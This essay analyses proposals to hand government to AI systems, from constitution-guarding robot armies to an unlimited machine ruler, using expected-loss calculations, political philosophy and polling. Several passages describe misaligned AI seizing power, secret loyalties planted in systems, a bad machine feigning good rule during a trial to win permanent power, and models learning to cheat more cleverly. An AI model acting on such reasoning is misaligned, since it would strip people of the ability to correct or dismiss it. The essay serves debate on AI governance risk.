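People who expect voters to lose power gradually might prefer to hand it over deliberately, to machines they have tested and on terms they have chosen. This strange idea may have more support than one might expect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies hold some version of it. She thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Her figure is more an impression than a measurement, since she opposes the idea and had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay.

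### Five designs

Scott Alexander, who distinguished handover from successionism, describes five forms a handover might take, starting with the weakest. He warns that they are speculative. The last column of the table is an inference from how each design would work.

| Design | Who gives the machine orders | What the machine decides | How people could dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army loyal to democracy | Elected officials | Which orders to refuse | By retraining it, which a plotter could also do |
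| Machine president | Nobody between elections | What a human president decides now | By voting it out, if the army respects the result |
| Parliament of delegates | Each citizen instructs one delegate | Laws, after bargaining with other delegates | By overriding the delegate and voting in person |
| Night watchman | Nobody | What counts as a catastrophe and how to prevent it | At the end of a fixed term, if it stands down |
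| Unlimited ruler | Nobody after the first instruction | Everything | Only with its permission |

One case shows how the designs differ. Suppose a president who expects to lose an election announces that foreign hackers have corrupted the voter rolls, and orders the army to close the polling stations. There was a hack, but it was minor. Human soldiers might refuse the order, and that risk helps deter presidents from giving it.

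### An army loyal to democracy

Alexander argues that if machine soldiers take orders from the president, the president can stage a coup at any time. If the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve each order, they and the president can stage one together. In principle, a majority of voters could approve every order with private digital keys, but he doubts that any country would set this up. He therefore suggests making the machines loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. Officials would command them in ordinary matters, but the machines would refuse to help overthrow the constitution.

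These machines would refuse the order to close the polling stations. *Rapid fire governance* reaches a similar position from American law, arguing that soldiers and federal employees already have a duty to refuse unconstitutional orders, so the AI systems that replace them should have it too. The paper also proposes letting Congress quickly suspend payment for the executive's AI computing, because a month's delay might give a fast-moving executive the equivalent of years to subvert democracy.

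This design changes less about government than the others, since people keep their human politicians. But refusing an order takes judgement, and the president's story about hackers is partly true. If the supreme court allowed a postponement and the legislature condemned it, the machines would have to choose between them, and whichever side they chose would win. Alexander calls the design "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Machine soldiers could also sincerely misjudge what loyalty to democracy required.

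A president who could revise the machines' loyalty with a software update could easily stage a coup. But if nobody could revise it, any mistake in the original would be permanent.

Governments may also resist such limits. *AI #159* describes a 2026 court fight between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. They disagreed partly over whether the department could use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose, including monitoring Americans. A government that objects to a supplier's limits on surveillance seems unlikely to buy an army that can refuse its orders.

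### A machine president

An army of machines that guarded the constitution would leave lawmaking to the same politicians. Alexander imagines candidates who frighten voters with AI-made propaganda, win, and share the country's wealth among their friends. He asks why the honest machines guarding such a government shouldn't govern instead, if they are better than the people in it.

A constitutional amendment could allow an AI system to run for president. In Alexander's example, four well-known American politicians run against a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is cleverer than they are, cannot lie and is selfless. It takes advice when others know better, and its policies are closer to the voter's views than any rival's.

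On those assumptions it is hard to justify voting for anyone else. But voters could not observe whether the machine had these qualities. They would see only its campaign, and a machine that merely sought power would have every reason to run the same one. Alexander thinks it too cynical to insist that such a candidate must have a hidden flaw. He says people are crooked timber, but a woodworking machine can cut an almost perfect right angle. A carpenter can check that angle with a set square, but the closest equivalent for a president is its record in office, which cannot show whether it would give up power after losing an election.

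In this version of the election case, the president who might stop the vote is a machine. An honest machine would have no selfish reason to stop it, but might conclude that propaganda was about to bring a dictator to power and that voters would later be grateful for a six-month delay. Human soldiers could refuse to enforce the delay, but soldiers running on the same model as the president would probably find its reasoning convincing. Voters could therefore rely on their power to dismiss the president only if the army did not share the president's judgement.

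### A parliament of delegates

Alexander's third design gives every citizen a machine delegate. The delegate learns the citizen's politics from essays, a questionnaire, or the name of a favourite commentator and a few points on which she disagrees with that commentator. It then votes as she would if she were cleverer, better informed and willing to negotiate for thousands of hours. She can override it on any issue and cast her own vote.

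Few people have time to read long bills, which is a weakness of direct democracy. The design addresses this because a delegate would read each bill in full. Alexander says interest groups keep trying to exploit this weakness in California, where voters decide many laws themselves. As an illustration, he invents an End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to ending homelessness and, in a clause near the end, $10 billion to the group behind it.

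But a company that supplied many delegates could change the law without tampering with any ballots. Suppose a company supplies 60 per cent of all delegates, and 52 per cent of all delegates would support a bill to regulate it. If the company switched one in twenty of its delegates from yes to no, support would fall by 3 percentage points, to 49 per cent. Each citizen could override her delegate, but she would first have to notice a change that affected only a few people in every hundred. Even with equal votes, wealthy citizens might have more influence because they could rent better negotiators.

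If a president ordered the army to close the polling stations, the delegates in a machine parliament could meet within seconds and vote to remove him. That would be much quicker than impeachment, but it would help only if the soldiers were loyal to the constitution and obeyed the parliament instead of the president.

The delegates themselves could also postpone the election by majority vote if they judged that their citizens would agree once they understood the hack. But many of those citizens might never have agreed. The further a delegate may depart from its citizen's current views, the less control she has over it through her instructions.

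### A night watchman

Parekh calls the fourth design "Night Watchman". The phrase traditionally describes a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. A machine watchman would only prevent catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Humans would govern everything else through whatever institutions they liked. The watchman would decide less than a machine president, but nobody could overrule it within its remit.

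One argument for an AI government limited to watching for catastrophic dangers is that a single country's failure can cause some of them. If a hundred countries policed their laboratories well and one did not, a plague could still start there and spread to all of them. An AI with this limited role could watch every country without setting anyone's taxes.

It would be hard to limit an AI to preventing catastrophes. To stop an engineered plague, it would have to monitor every laboratory, and perhaps every place where someone could build one. It would also need a definition of catastrophe. If only mass death counted, a president could cancel an election without interference. If lasting tyranny counted too, the AI would stop the president's army. It would then become a constitutional court that no government could disobey, deciding whether a six-month postponement of an election, a court packed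 with loyalists or the arrest of newspaper editors was also a step towards tyranny.

A fixed term of, say, ten years might not give people a chance to reconsider, because a machine strong enough to stop any army could ignore the end of its term. A simple off switch would be no better, because anyone who wanted to start a war or release a plague would try to use the switch first.

### An unlimited ruler

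Alexander calls his fifth design "God". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They might simply ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo takes this to be the design Alexander prefers.

Removing every limit on a machine ruler makes some sense if the machine really is good and wise. Any list of goals leaves something out, and a rule written today may prevent a wiser ruler from doing something everyone would later welcome. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the related proposal that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on philosophy and change their values as a result, but only once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested.

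Those conditions are hard to combine with changing values. A test before the handover examines the values the machine has then, but reflection is meant to change them. Supporters could answer that people should test how a machine reasons about values, as a university might appoint a judge of essays without knowing what the judge will decide. But people would find it much harder to judge the moral reasoning of a mind far beyond their own than to check whether it lied in a test.

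If a machine ruled without limits, no president could order an army to stop an election unless the machine allowed it. The machine might keep elections because people valued them, or abolish them because it could already predict what people wanted. Anyone who objected would have nobody else to appeal to. Teslo asks how people could establish that such a machine was benevolent, and how most of humanity could be said to have consented to its rule. A worldwide referendum could supply some consent, but the voters could still be wrong about the machine.

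### Government as a service

All five designs rest on Alexander's view that a liberal state exists to help individuals fulfil their own goals, by providing things such as public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that cities would eventually use robots to collect rubbish if robots did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently if robots made better laws.

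He thinks much of the resistance comes from a nationalist feeling that the leader should be one of us. He points out that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 cannot have cared much whether their president looked like them. They presumably wanted competence, good judgement and integrity, and on his assumptions a machine would have more of each.

The argument has force where governments fail to provide things that everyone wants. If a machine health ministry saved 10,000 more lives a year than a human one, people who preferred human ministers would be asking others to die for that preference. However, the people who would gain most from better government often live under the rulers least likely to give up power.

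People agree more about what makes good rubbish collection than about what makes good government. A city can count the missed bins and hire another company. Governments also decide which jobs need doing and who should pay for them. One machine might lengthen lives by banning dangerous sports, while another might leave people free to take the risk. Nobody can say which governed better without deciding how much safety matters compared with freedom. The service argument is therefore stronger for letting machines carry out agreed tasks than for letting them set priorities.

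Voters in 2008 could rely on Obama's self-interest as well as his character, because he would have to live under the laws he signed and would become a private citizen again after leaving office. A machine would not have the same personal stake in its decisions. For example, it would not lose a son in a foolish war it had started. Supporters can reply that an aligned machine would not need such an incentive to take care. That is true, but the case for machine government then depends entirely on alignment.

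*Being Against Handoverism* reproduces a statement in which Amodei points out that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, and thinks that even if it were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. His comparison to autocracy fits the watchman and the unlimited ruler well, but it fits the machine president less well, since voters would choose that president and could replace it, as long as elections still worked.

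### Impartial and incorruptible machines

A machine has no campaign to pay for and no relatives to favour, which was the attraction of Albania's AI minister. Inspectors could also test a machine judge for bias by giving it the same case twice and changing only the defendant's name. If the sentence changed, they would have found a bias that would be almost impossible to prove in a human judge.

But the economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *AI #191*, warns that powerful parties will press AI companies to slant any system in charge of something important. Someone who now has to bribe many officials could then concentrate on one company.

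Suppose 2 per cent of a country's 1,000 judges take bribes. A person who loses unfairly before one of those 20 judges can appeal to another court. Now suppose one AI model replaces all the judges, with a 2 per cent chance that somebody has secretly slanted it. The average number of corrupt judges is still 20, but there is a 98 per cent chance of none and a 2 per cent chance of 1,000. If the model is slanted, the same slanted model also hears the appeal. Using models from several companies would help only if the same people could not put pressure on all the companies.

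Some institutions also have purposes other than accuracy. *AI #191* argues that a jury's purpose is to check abuses and protect the innocent, sometimes against the letter of the law. A machine that found the facts more reliably would not do that job. The post suggests a human jury that can question AI systems and can overrule them, but only deliberately. This would keep some of the machine's accuracy without making it a ruler.

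Supporters could fairly point out that humans often fail to check those in power, and that machines might refuse unlawful orders more reliably. Impartiality is therefore an argument for using machines to restrain human rulers, as well as for letting machines rule.

### Agreements that rivals cannot enforce

Rival states can agree that a race in dangerous technology is bad for both of them and still race, because neither can trust the other to stop. The two governments lack someone to enforce a bargain, so a wise adviser could not solve this commitment problem.

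Suppose two countries each get 5 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose they agree to hold back, and a machine inspector catches cheating 80 per cent of the time and imposes a penalty of *P*. Cheating would then be worth 7 − 0.8*P* on average, so a penalty above 2.5 would make both countries prefer to keep the agreement.

The machine could do this without governing either country. Each country could deposit assets worth 3, such as gold or computing power, in a neutral country and lose them if the machine caught it cheating. Cheating would then be worth 7 − 0.8 × 3 = 4.6, less than the 5 it would get from holding back. The machine would need access to both countries' laboratories and control of the deposits, but no say over their laws.

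Deposits fail to deter cheating when the prize is very large. If a secret breakthrough would bring permanent supremacy worth 100, each country would have to deposit about 119, which is more than supremacy is worth. Only an enforcer stronger than either country, and able to physically stop the breakthrough, would be enough. The case for a machine watchman is most persuasive here, because no human institution has that power over the largest countries.

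The rivalry between the two countries would make such an enforcer useful but also hard to create. The country that expected to win the race would have little reason to accept it, and each side would suspect the other of hiding a preference in the enforcer's code. The two countries could build it together and let each other's engineers inspect everything, but they would then be relying on those engineers to find a hidden loyalty in a system more capable than they are.

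### Rule by the few who command the machines

Alexander's most urgent argument is that people may not be able to keep democracy as it is now. Once machines can replace workers and soldiers, a ruler may no longer need anyone's consent. The realistic alternative to a machine ruler might then be a small group of humans with a machine army.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials who might refuse orders with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later bought, which would appear to serve the constitution until the day of the coup. A small group with sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's could use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into rivals' computers.

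*liberty by design up to speed version* argues that a country should assume it will one day elect a would-be tyrant and design its institutions to survive him. If the country automates its army and executive without strengthening the checks on them, its people may permanently lose their freedom.

Secret loyalties are a danger under machine government too. If a machine president secretly served the head of the company that made it, that person would be a tyrant, ruling through a machine that voters had elected because they thought no one controlled it. Handing government to machines avoids human tyranny only if people can rule out such loyalties.

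It is also uncertain whether a human tyrant would be worse than a hostile machine. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, notes that current AI models are in many ways more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers can choose what to reward in a machine. But developers sometimes reward behavior they did not intend to, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

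How a ruler gains power is also evidence about the ruler. If a machine seized power, that would show its training had failed, perhaps so badly that it wanted nothing humans value. A human tyrant would probably still want people to exist, even if only for their admiration. If people handed power to a machine instead, they would not have the evidence against it that a seizure provides, but they would have no proof of its goodwill either.

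### Weighing tyranny against misalignment

One way to choose between human and machine rule is to compare their expected losses. Suppose that continued human rule carries a 0.3 chance of a lasting tyranny, and that such a tyranny is a loss of 60 on a scale where rule by a misaligned machine is a loss of 100. If neither kind of rule carries any other loss, the expected loss from human rule is 0.3 × 60 = 18, and the expected loss from machine rule is 100 times the chance that the machine is misaligned. Machine rule is therefore better only if that chance is below 0.18.

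In general, the threshold is the chance of tyranny multiplied by the loss from tyranny, divided by the loss from a misaligned ruler:

| Chance of human tyranny | Loss from tyranny | Loss from a misaligned ruler | Machine rule is better if the chance of misalignment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 100 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
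| 0.1 | 60 | 100 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.36 |

People who agree about the facts can reach opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks a human tyrant would be worse than a misaligned machine might accept a 40 per cent chance of misalignment. Someone who expects a misaligned machine to kill everyone, and who counts the generations that would never be born, might refuse a 2 per cent chance.

The threshold also depends on the length of the period considered. A tyranny risk of 1.2 per cent a year adds up to about 0.3 over thirty years but about 0.7 over a hundred, which would raise the threshold from 0.18 to 0.42. As Alexander says, the defenders of freedom must win every time, while a would-be dictator needs to win only once. A longer period favours machine rule only if people take the risk of misalignment once, at the start. If the machine's aims could change later, that risk would also grow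 with time.

The calculation counts no loss from living under an aligned machine ruler. If that were a loss of 10, because people no longer decided for themselves, the threshold would fall from 0.18 to about 0.09. If it were a loss of 18 or more, no degree of confidence in the machine would be enough to justify accepting its rule.

Some current estimates of the danger are far above these thresholds. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His estimate covers the chance that some AI systems take power, which is different from the chance that a machine people had chosen and tested would turn out to be misaligned. But it is still a reason to doubt the methods that would produce the machines people could choose from.

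The risk of misalignment also counts against continued human rule, because people who refuse a handover may lose power anyway. Suppose a misaligned machine would seize control half the time without a handover, and the 0.3 chance of tyranny applies otherwise. If *m* is the chance of misalignment, human rule has an expected loss of 50*m* + 18 × (1 − 0.5*m*), compared with 100*m* for machine rule. The threshold below which machine rule has the lower expected loss rises to about 0.31. If the chance of misalignment is one half, refusing a handover is still better, but by less than the simpler calculation suggests.

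Testing could lower the chance that a governing machine is misaligned. If half of all candidate machines were misaligned and a test passed every aligned one, it would have to catch 78 per cent of the misaligned ones to bring that chance below 0.18. But a misaligned candidate would have a strong reason to pass. Christiano says when developers penalize models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A test that caught 78 per cent of today's misaligned models might catch far fewer of the ones capable enough to govern.

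### Stopping tyrants without a machine ruler

The comparison so far leaves out the option of using machines against tyranny while humans continue to govern. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies and governments adopt rules against AI systems helping with a coup, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

Suppose an army loyal to the constitution cut the chance of tyranny from 0.3 to 0.1 and had a 0.05 chance of being misaligned, which would again cause a loss of 100. Its expected loss would be 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 60 = 10.7. A machine president would then be the better choice only if its chance of misalignment were below 0.107, instead of 0.18.

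This depends on the soldiers being easier to align than a president. If the soldiers and the president each had a 0.15 chance of misalignment, the expected loss would be 20.1 from the army and only 15 from the president. People would already have taken the greater risk when they armed the machines, and would gain by letting them govern too. Alexander argues in roughly this way from the Kemalist army to the machine president, although the expected loss of 15 leaves out the army the president would also need.

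Machine soldiers may be easier to align than machine governments, because engineers can stage thousands of attempted coups and check whether the soldiers refuse to take part, but they cannot rehearse decades of government. Even so, a soldier ordered to close a polling station would have to judge whether the order was lawful, and a president with a partly true story would exploit any mistake in that judgement.

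## The case against accepting machine government

Some objections to machine government apply even if the machine is aligned and governs well, because people would still live under a ruler they could not match. Others depend on the chance that the machine is misaligned and nobody can remove it.

### Domination and the kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of an older republican tradition, thinks freedom requires the absence of domination, which is subjection to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. A slave might have a master so fond of him that he has not been given an order in thirty years. He chooses his own work, keeps his wages and goes where he likes. He is free if freedom means only that nobody stops people from doing what they want, but Pettit would say he is not, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow.

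The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to superintelligence. He begins with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers that had gained control might "decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have concluded that they must make such machines friendly, but Sparrow thinks friendliness would not be enough, because even a kind owner's pet has the run of the house only for as long as its owner allows.

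Pettit defines power as arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A government need not dominate its citizens by taxing them, because they can challenge the tax law in court, campaign against it and vote out the government that passed it.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify its decisions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He sees some merit in the objection that a friendly machine might consult people before acting, but a superintelligence could consult everyone and still be impossible to stop.

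Citizens pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without needing to bow and scrape. Sparrow expects that people who survived only through a machine's goodwill would have a strong incentive to please it, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

Sparrow's argument is weakest against a machine that could never want to harm people. He admits that such a machine is a hard case for republican intuitions, but says it would still dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to. Yet a bridge could kill everyone crossing it, and nobody thinks it dominates them, because it has no will that could turn against them. A machine with permanently safe motives would be a little like the bridge, except that it would also decide what counted as harm. Sparrow's better reply is that he doubts anyone could make a superintelligence's motives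 permanently safe, and that trying might lock in a mistaken idea of human interests.

Another difficulty is that if the mere power to interfere counts as domination, every citizen of every democracy is already dominated, because any country's army could depose its government. A republican can answer that the soldiers would first have to persuade each other, and that many would refuse. Domination is then a matter of degree, depending on how hard it is for those with power to misuse it. Misuse could be easier with an army of machines running copies of one model, since there might be no soldiers who would refuse.

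A ruler bound by law or open to dismissal may not dominate people at all. By this standard, the five designs for a handover differ greatly:

- The parliament of delegates comes closest to passing, because each citizen can overrule her delegate on any issue. The companies that supply the delegates could still gain arbitrary power.
- A machine president passes if the soldiers who would have to remove it do not share its judgement.
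- An army loyal to democracy leaves people free to change their laws and politicians. But if nobody can retrain the army, everyone has to accept its reading of the constitution.
- The night watchman fails, because it must be stronger than any human army, and only its own restraint would keep it to its limited task.
- The unlimited ruler fails by design.

Failing the test does not prove that people should refuse machine government. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognize what they are giving up. It is more reasonable to treat domination as a loss that benefits could outweigh. The size of the loss depends on how free people are to begin with. A citizen of a working democracy would lose more than someone already ruled by a dictator, whose new ruler might be kinder.

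### Whether a better government would have the right to rule

Amodei objects to machine government even if it would make better decisions. In the November 2026 post that NDTV Profit reproduced, he wrote that people should "never" give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

Some familiar arguments against autocracy apply less well to machines. Autocrats enrich their families, punish people who bring bad news, and often leave a struggle for power when they die. A machine has no family, could collect the bad news itself, and need not die. But death has ended some of the worst autocracies, so a bad machine might last longer than any dictator. The objection that nobody gave the ruler the right to rule and nobody can take its power away applies unchanged to machines. Amodei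 makes a similar argument when he says the case against autocracy would hold even if autocrats made better decisions.

His "never" is harder to defend, because security can include survival. If an engineered plague would otherwise kill a billion people, many would give up some self-government to prevent it. Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War, but Parliament had to renew the postponement every year. People may therefore be justified in giving up a good deal of control in an emergency if they can get it back.

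In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher worried about algorithms that governments already used, for example to choose whose taxes to audit, rather than about machines seizing power. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organize decisions and limit how people can take part in them.

Danaher modelled his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. Estlund argues that knowing best how to achieve good results does not by itself give experts the best claim to rule, because a government must also justify its decisions with reasons that the people affected can understand. Danaher argues that algorithms may fail this requirement even more often than experts do. In his view, legitimate procedures must let people understand decisions and take part in them, and growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both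 harder.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item on any shelf that has room, so a saucepan may end up beside a novel. The workers can understand that this saves space, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm. He fears that governments could likewise adopt systems that work well and gradually lose the ability to make public decisions without them.

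He does not think it is enough for citizens to know a system's general purpose. Suppose a tax office tells a shopkeeper only that its program identifies likely tax evaders. She cannot argue with that. To treat her as an equal, the office would have to let her examine the factors behind the decision, though not every line of code. Danaher gives several reasons why this is difficult:

- Companies and governments keep their programs secret.
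- Programs that learn from data often cannot show why they produced a particular result.
- Many programs interact, so understanding one of them may not explain the decision.

AI systems can now explain their decisions in plain language, which the programs Danaher described often could not. The system might give the shopkeeper a clear reason for choosing her, but she would still need to know whether it was true. If the stated reason was her large cash payments, an auditor could remove them from her file and see whether the system still chose her. Such checks would be much harder for a decision about war or the economy, because nobody can run it again with one fact changed.

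Danaher's argument holds in a narrower form, in which somebody independent of the ruler must understand its decisions well enough to object. Hardly any government would be legitimate if every citizen had to follow every decision. Few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but independent economists and opposition parties can understand the bank's reasoning well enough to attack it in public, and other citizens can rely on them. Citizens would lose that protection if none of a superintelligence's critics could understand its reasoning.

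Danaher weighs the loss of participation against other considerations and does not conclude that governments should dismantle such systems, so his conclusion is weaker than Amodei's. He points out that the systems can help understaffed tax offices catch evaders, and that well-designed ones might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts that people can easily keep these benefits while preserving their own part in decisions.

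Voters might also freely choose a machine, as in Alexander's imagined presidential election. It would be odd to say that a machine with 60 per cent of the vote had no right to govern, but that a human with 51 per cent did. Neither Amodei nor Danaher gives a convincing reason why a machine that faced regular elections and critics who could understand it would be illegitimate just for being a machine.

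A free vote cannot justify permanent rule in the same way. Suppose people vote from age 18 until they die at 78, and every age group is the same size. Thirty years after the vote, half the electorate will have had no say in it, and after sixty years nobody who voted will be left. A human constitution also binds people who never voted for it, but they can usually amend it.

### The cost of being unable to go back

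The case against permanent machine rule does not depend on any particular view of freedom. Suppose machine rule has a 0.8 chance of going well, with a gain of 10, and a 0.2 chance of going badly, with a loss of 100. If it is permanent, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If people can end bad rule after losing only 5, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

The machine is equally likely to rule badly in both cases, so the difference of 19 comes entirely from people's ability to dismiss it. With these gains and losses, permanent rule is worth accepting only if the chance of bad rule is below one in eleven. If people could always end bad rule in time, they could accept a chance of up to two in three.

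In practice, an attempt to dismiss the machine might fail, and people would then suffer the full loss of 100:

| Chance that people can end bad rule in time | Expected value of machine rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | −12 |
| 50% | −2.5 |
| 63% | About 0 |
| 90% | 5.1 |
| 100% | 7 |

The important question is whether people could remove a bad ruler. A country could practise dismissing its machine government every year, but a good machine would presumably leave office when voters asked, so the exercise wouldn't show whether a bad one would. A misaligned machine that had run the police and the power supply for years would have a reason to resist and the means to do it.

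People could try to reduce the risk by checking the machine's values before making its rule permanent, perhaps with a ten-year trial. But a bad machine might govern well during the trial if it understood that doing so would bring it permanent power. If nine in ten bad machines could do this, a successful trial would lower the chance that the machine was bad from 0.20 to only about 0.18, and permanent rule would still be worth about −10. If only one in ten could do it, the chance would fall to about 0.02, and permanent rule would be worth about 7.

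A trial of machine government could show that a machine is benevolent only if people knew how well a bad machine could pretend. More years of good government would help if pretending became harder over time, but not if the machine could keep pretending indefinitely. Teslo doubts that people could ever confirm a machine's benevolence. This may be too pessimistic, since researchers might learn to examine its aims directly, but a good record in office would not be enough by itself.

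A supporter of permanent rule could object that a gain of 10 is too small, since the gain might be far larger if machine rule ended poverty and most disease. In this example, even permanent rule has a positive expected value if the gain is above 25. But revocable rule would be better by 19 whatever the gain.

If voters can revoke a machine's rule, they might panic and dismiss a good machine. Suppose they dismissed half of all good machines after gaining only 2 from each. Revocable rule would still be worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) − 0.2 × 5 = 3.8, compared with −12 for permanent rule.

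The best argument for permanent machine rule is that refusing it may also have irreversible results, such as a lasting human tyranny or an engineered plague. A machine guard that people could switch off might not prevent either. Someone who thinks such a disaster is likely, and that only a permanent machine could prevent it, has a reason to accept the gamble. For everyone else, the calculation strongly favours a revocable trial over a permanent handover. The calculation also assumes that a good machine stays good, and any chance that it might change strengthens the case against permanence.

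### Comfort without control

Some would refuse machine rule even if it were certain to make people rich and safe. In a November 2026 essay, Teslo argues that in the happier visions of a handover, people live comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

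Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of his New York Times column of October 2026, offers a thought experiment about giving up control to AI. Americans can press a red button that makes China by far the most powerful country in the world, and so advanced that Americans can barely understand what happens at the frontier of science and industry. In return, Americans become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they can never take back the control they give up. Klein then asks readers to put AI in China's place.

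Klein uses his father, a mathematician, as an example of what people might lose. OpenAI's systems solved two problems at the centre of his father's field in an afternoon, though both had seemed completely out of reach. Klein acknowledges that he never understood his father's work, but he sees a fundamental difference between a world in which some people understand the frontier of knowledge and one in which nobody does.

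The button makes people give up several things at once. Danes do not lead the world in science or industry, and they depend on foreign technology that few of them understand, but they elect their own parliament and write their own laws. A country can lose its lead, or never have one, and still govern itself. Americans who refused the button might be protecting their status rather than their freedom. Klein's case is more persuasive if the superior power also makes Americans' decisions for them. He expects AI to do this as companies and governments give up control in small steps.

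Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, objects that Klein's dilemma describes life as it looks to people at the top of society. He points out that most people already live under decisions made by strangers who rarely ask their opinion, and depend on medicines and power grids they could not explain. He argues that societies control complicated technology through institutions such as licensing and liability, without most people having to understand it. In his view, people's sense of autonomy depends on being heard and treated with dignity at work, in health care and in their dealings with the state.

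He also cites research on the board game Go, in which a computer beat one of the world's best players in 2016. A study of more than 5.8 million moves over 71 years found that professional players made better decisions after such programs appeared. A superior machine can therefore help people get better at something they care about, but these players were still choosing their own moves. Under machine government, people might learn a great deal about politics from the ruler but have no political decisions to make.

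Fondacaro's reply weakens the claim that people need to understand the frontier of knowledge to live well. It does much less to justify machine rule, because the institutions he relies on are run by people whom others can question, sue or replace. He insists that people need a real voice, since a machine could also make them feel heard while ignoring what they said. If someone has little say today, that is a reason to give her more, although she would also have less to lose under machine rule.

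Fondacaro describes control as collective rather than held separately by each mind, which gives people a reason to keep political control. In a country with 50 million voters, one vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen could give hers up and notice no difference. But if all 50 million gave up their votes, they could no longer change the government. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* traces the word "autonomy" to a city's power to make its own laws. People who care little about their own votes may still value belonging to a community that governs itself.

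The argument about purpose is less convincing. Most people find purpose in family, friends, work, religion or sport rather than in government, and a machine government could leave these alone. Losing paid work might deprive many people of something they need, but that could also happen under human government if machines did the work. Fondacaro reports that Klein draws on the political thinker Francis Fukuyama to argue that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity. A machine government could leave room for recognition and struggle, though the winners would know that machines made the most important decisions.

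### What people say they would accept

Opinion polls give some idea of whether people would consent to government by AI, but the results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it.

In the survey most favourable to machine government, pollsters interviewed 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025. They asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", respondents would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions" (Washington Times, 2025). Forty-one per cent were in favour, including 21 per cent who were strongly in favour, and 49 per cent were opposed (Rasmussen Reports, *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power*, 2025).

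The Heartland Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, ran the survey with Rasmussen and found 55 per cent support among self-described conservatives. 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds* reports that 36 per cent would let AI control individual rights, including speech and religious practices, and 35 per cent would let it control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war.

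There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Respondents were told that progress in AI had led "some to suggest that AI take a more influential role" (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2025). The survey excluded everyone aged 40 or over. Asking people to assume that AI keeps improving may also have led them to imagine a machine that governs well, and the wording about lawmakers did not mention whether voters could take the power back. A Heartland official said young voters believed the current system was failing them economically and politically. If so, some may have been expressing anger at politicians rather than confidence in machines.

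A broader survey found more resistance to a smaller change, giving AI a role in decisions about how to govern the country. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, using a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60 per cent opposed this. By contrast, 74 per cent wanted AI to play a role in weather forecasting and 70 per cent in detecting financial crime. Respondents seemed to distinguish between carrying out a task and deciding what a country should do, much as Amodei does.

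The samples and questions were too different for the two results to show that support grew between June and November. Younger people may be more open to machine government, or the Rasmussen wording may have made it sound more attractive. Interest in the idea dates back to at least 2021, when about half of the Europeans in a survey by Spain's IE University favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an AI system.

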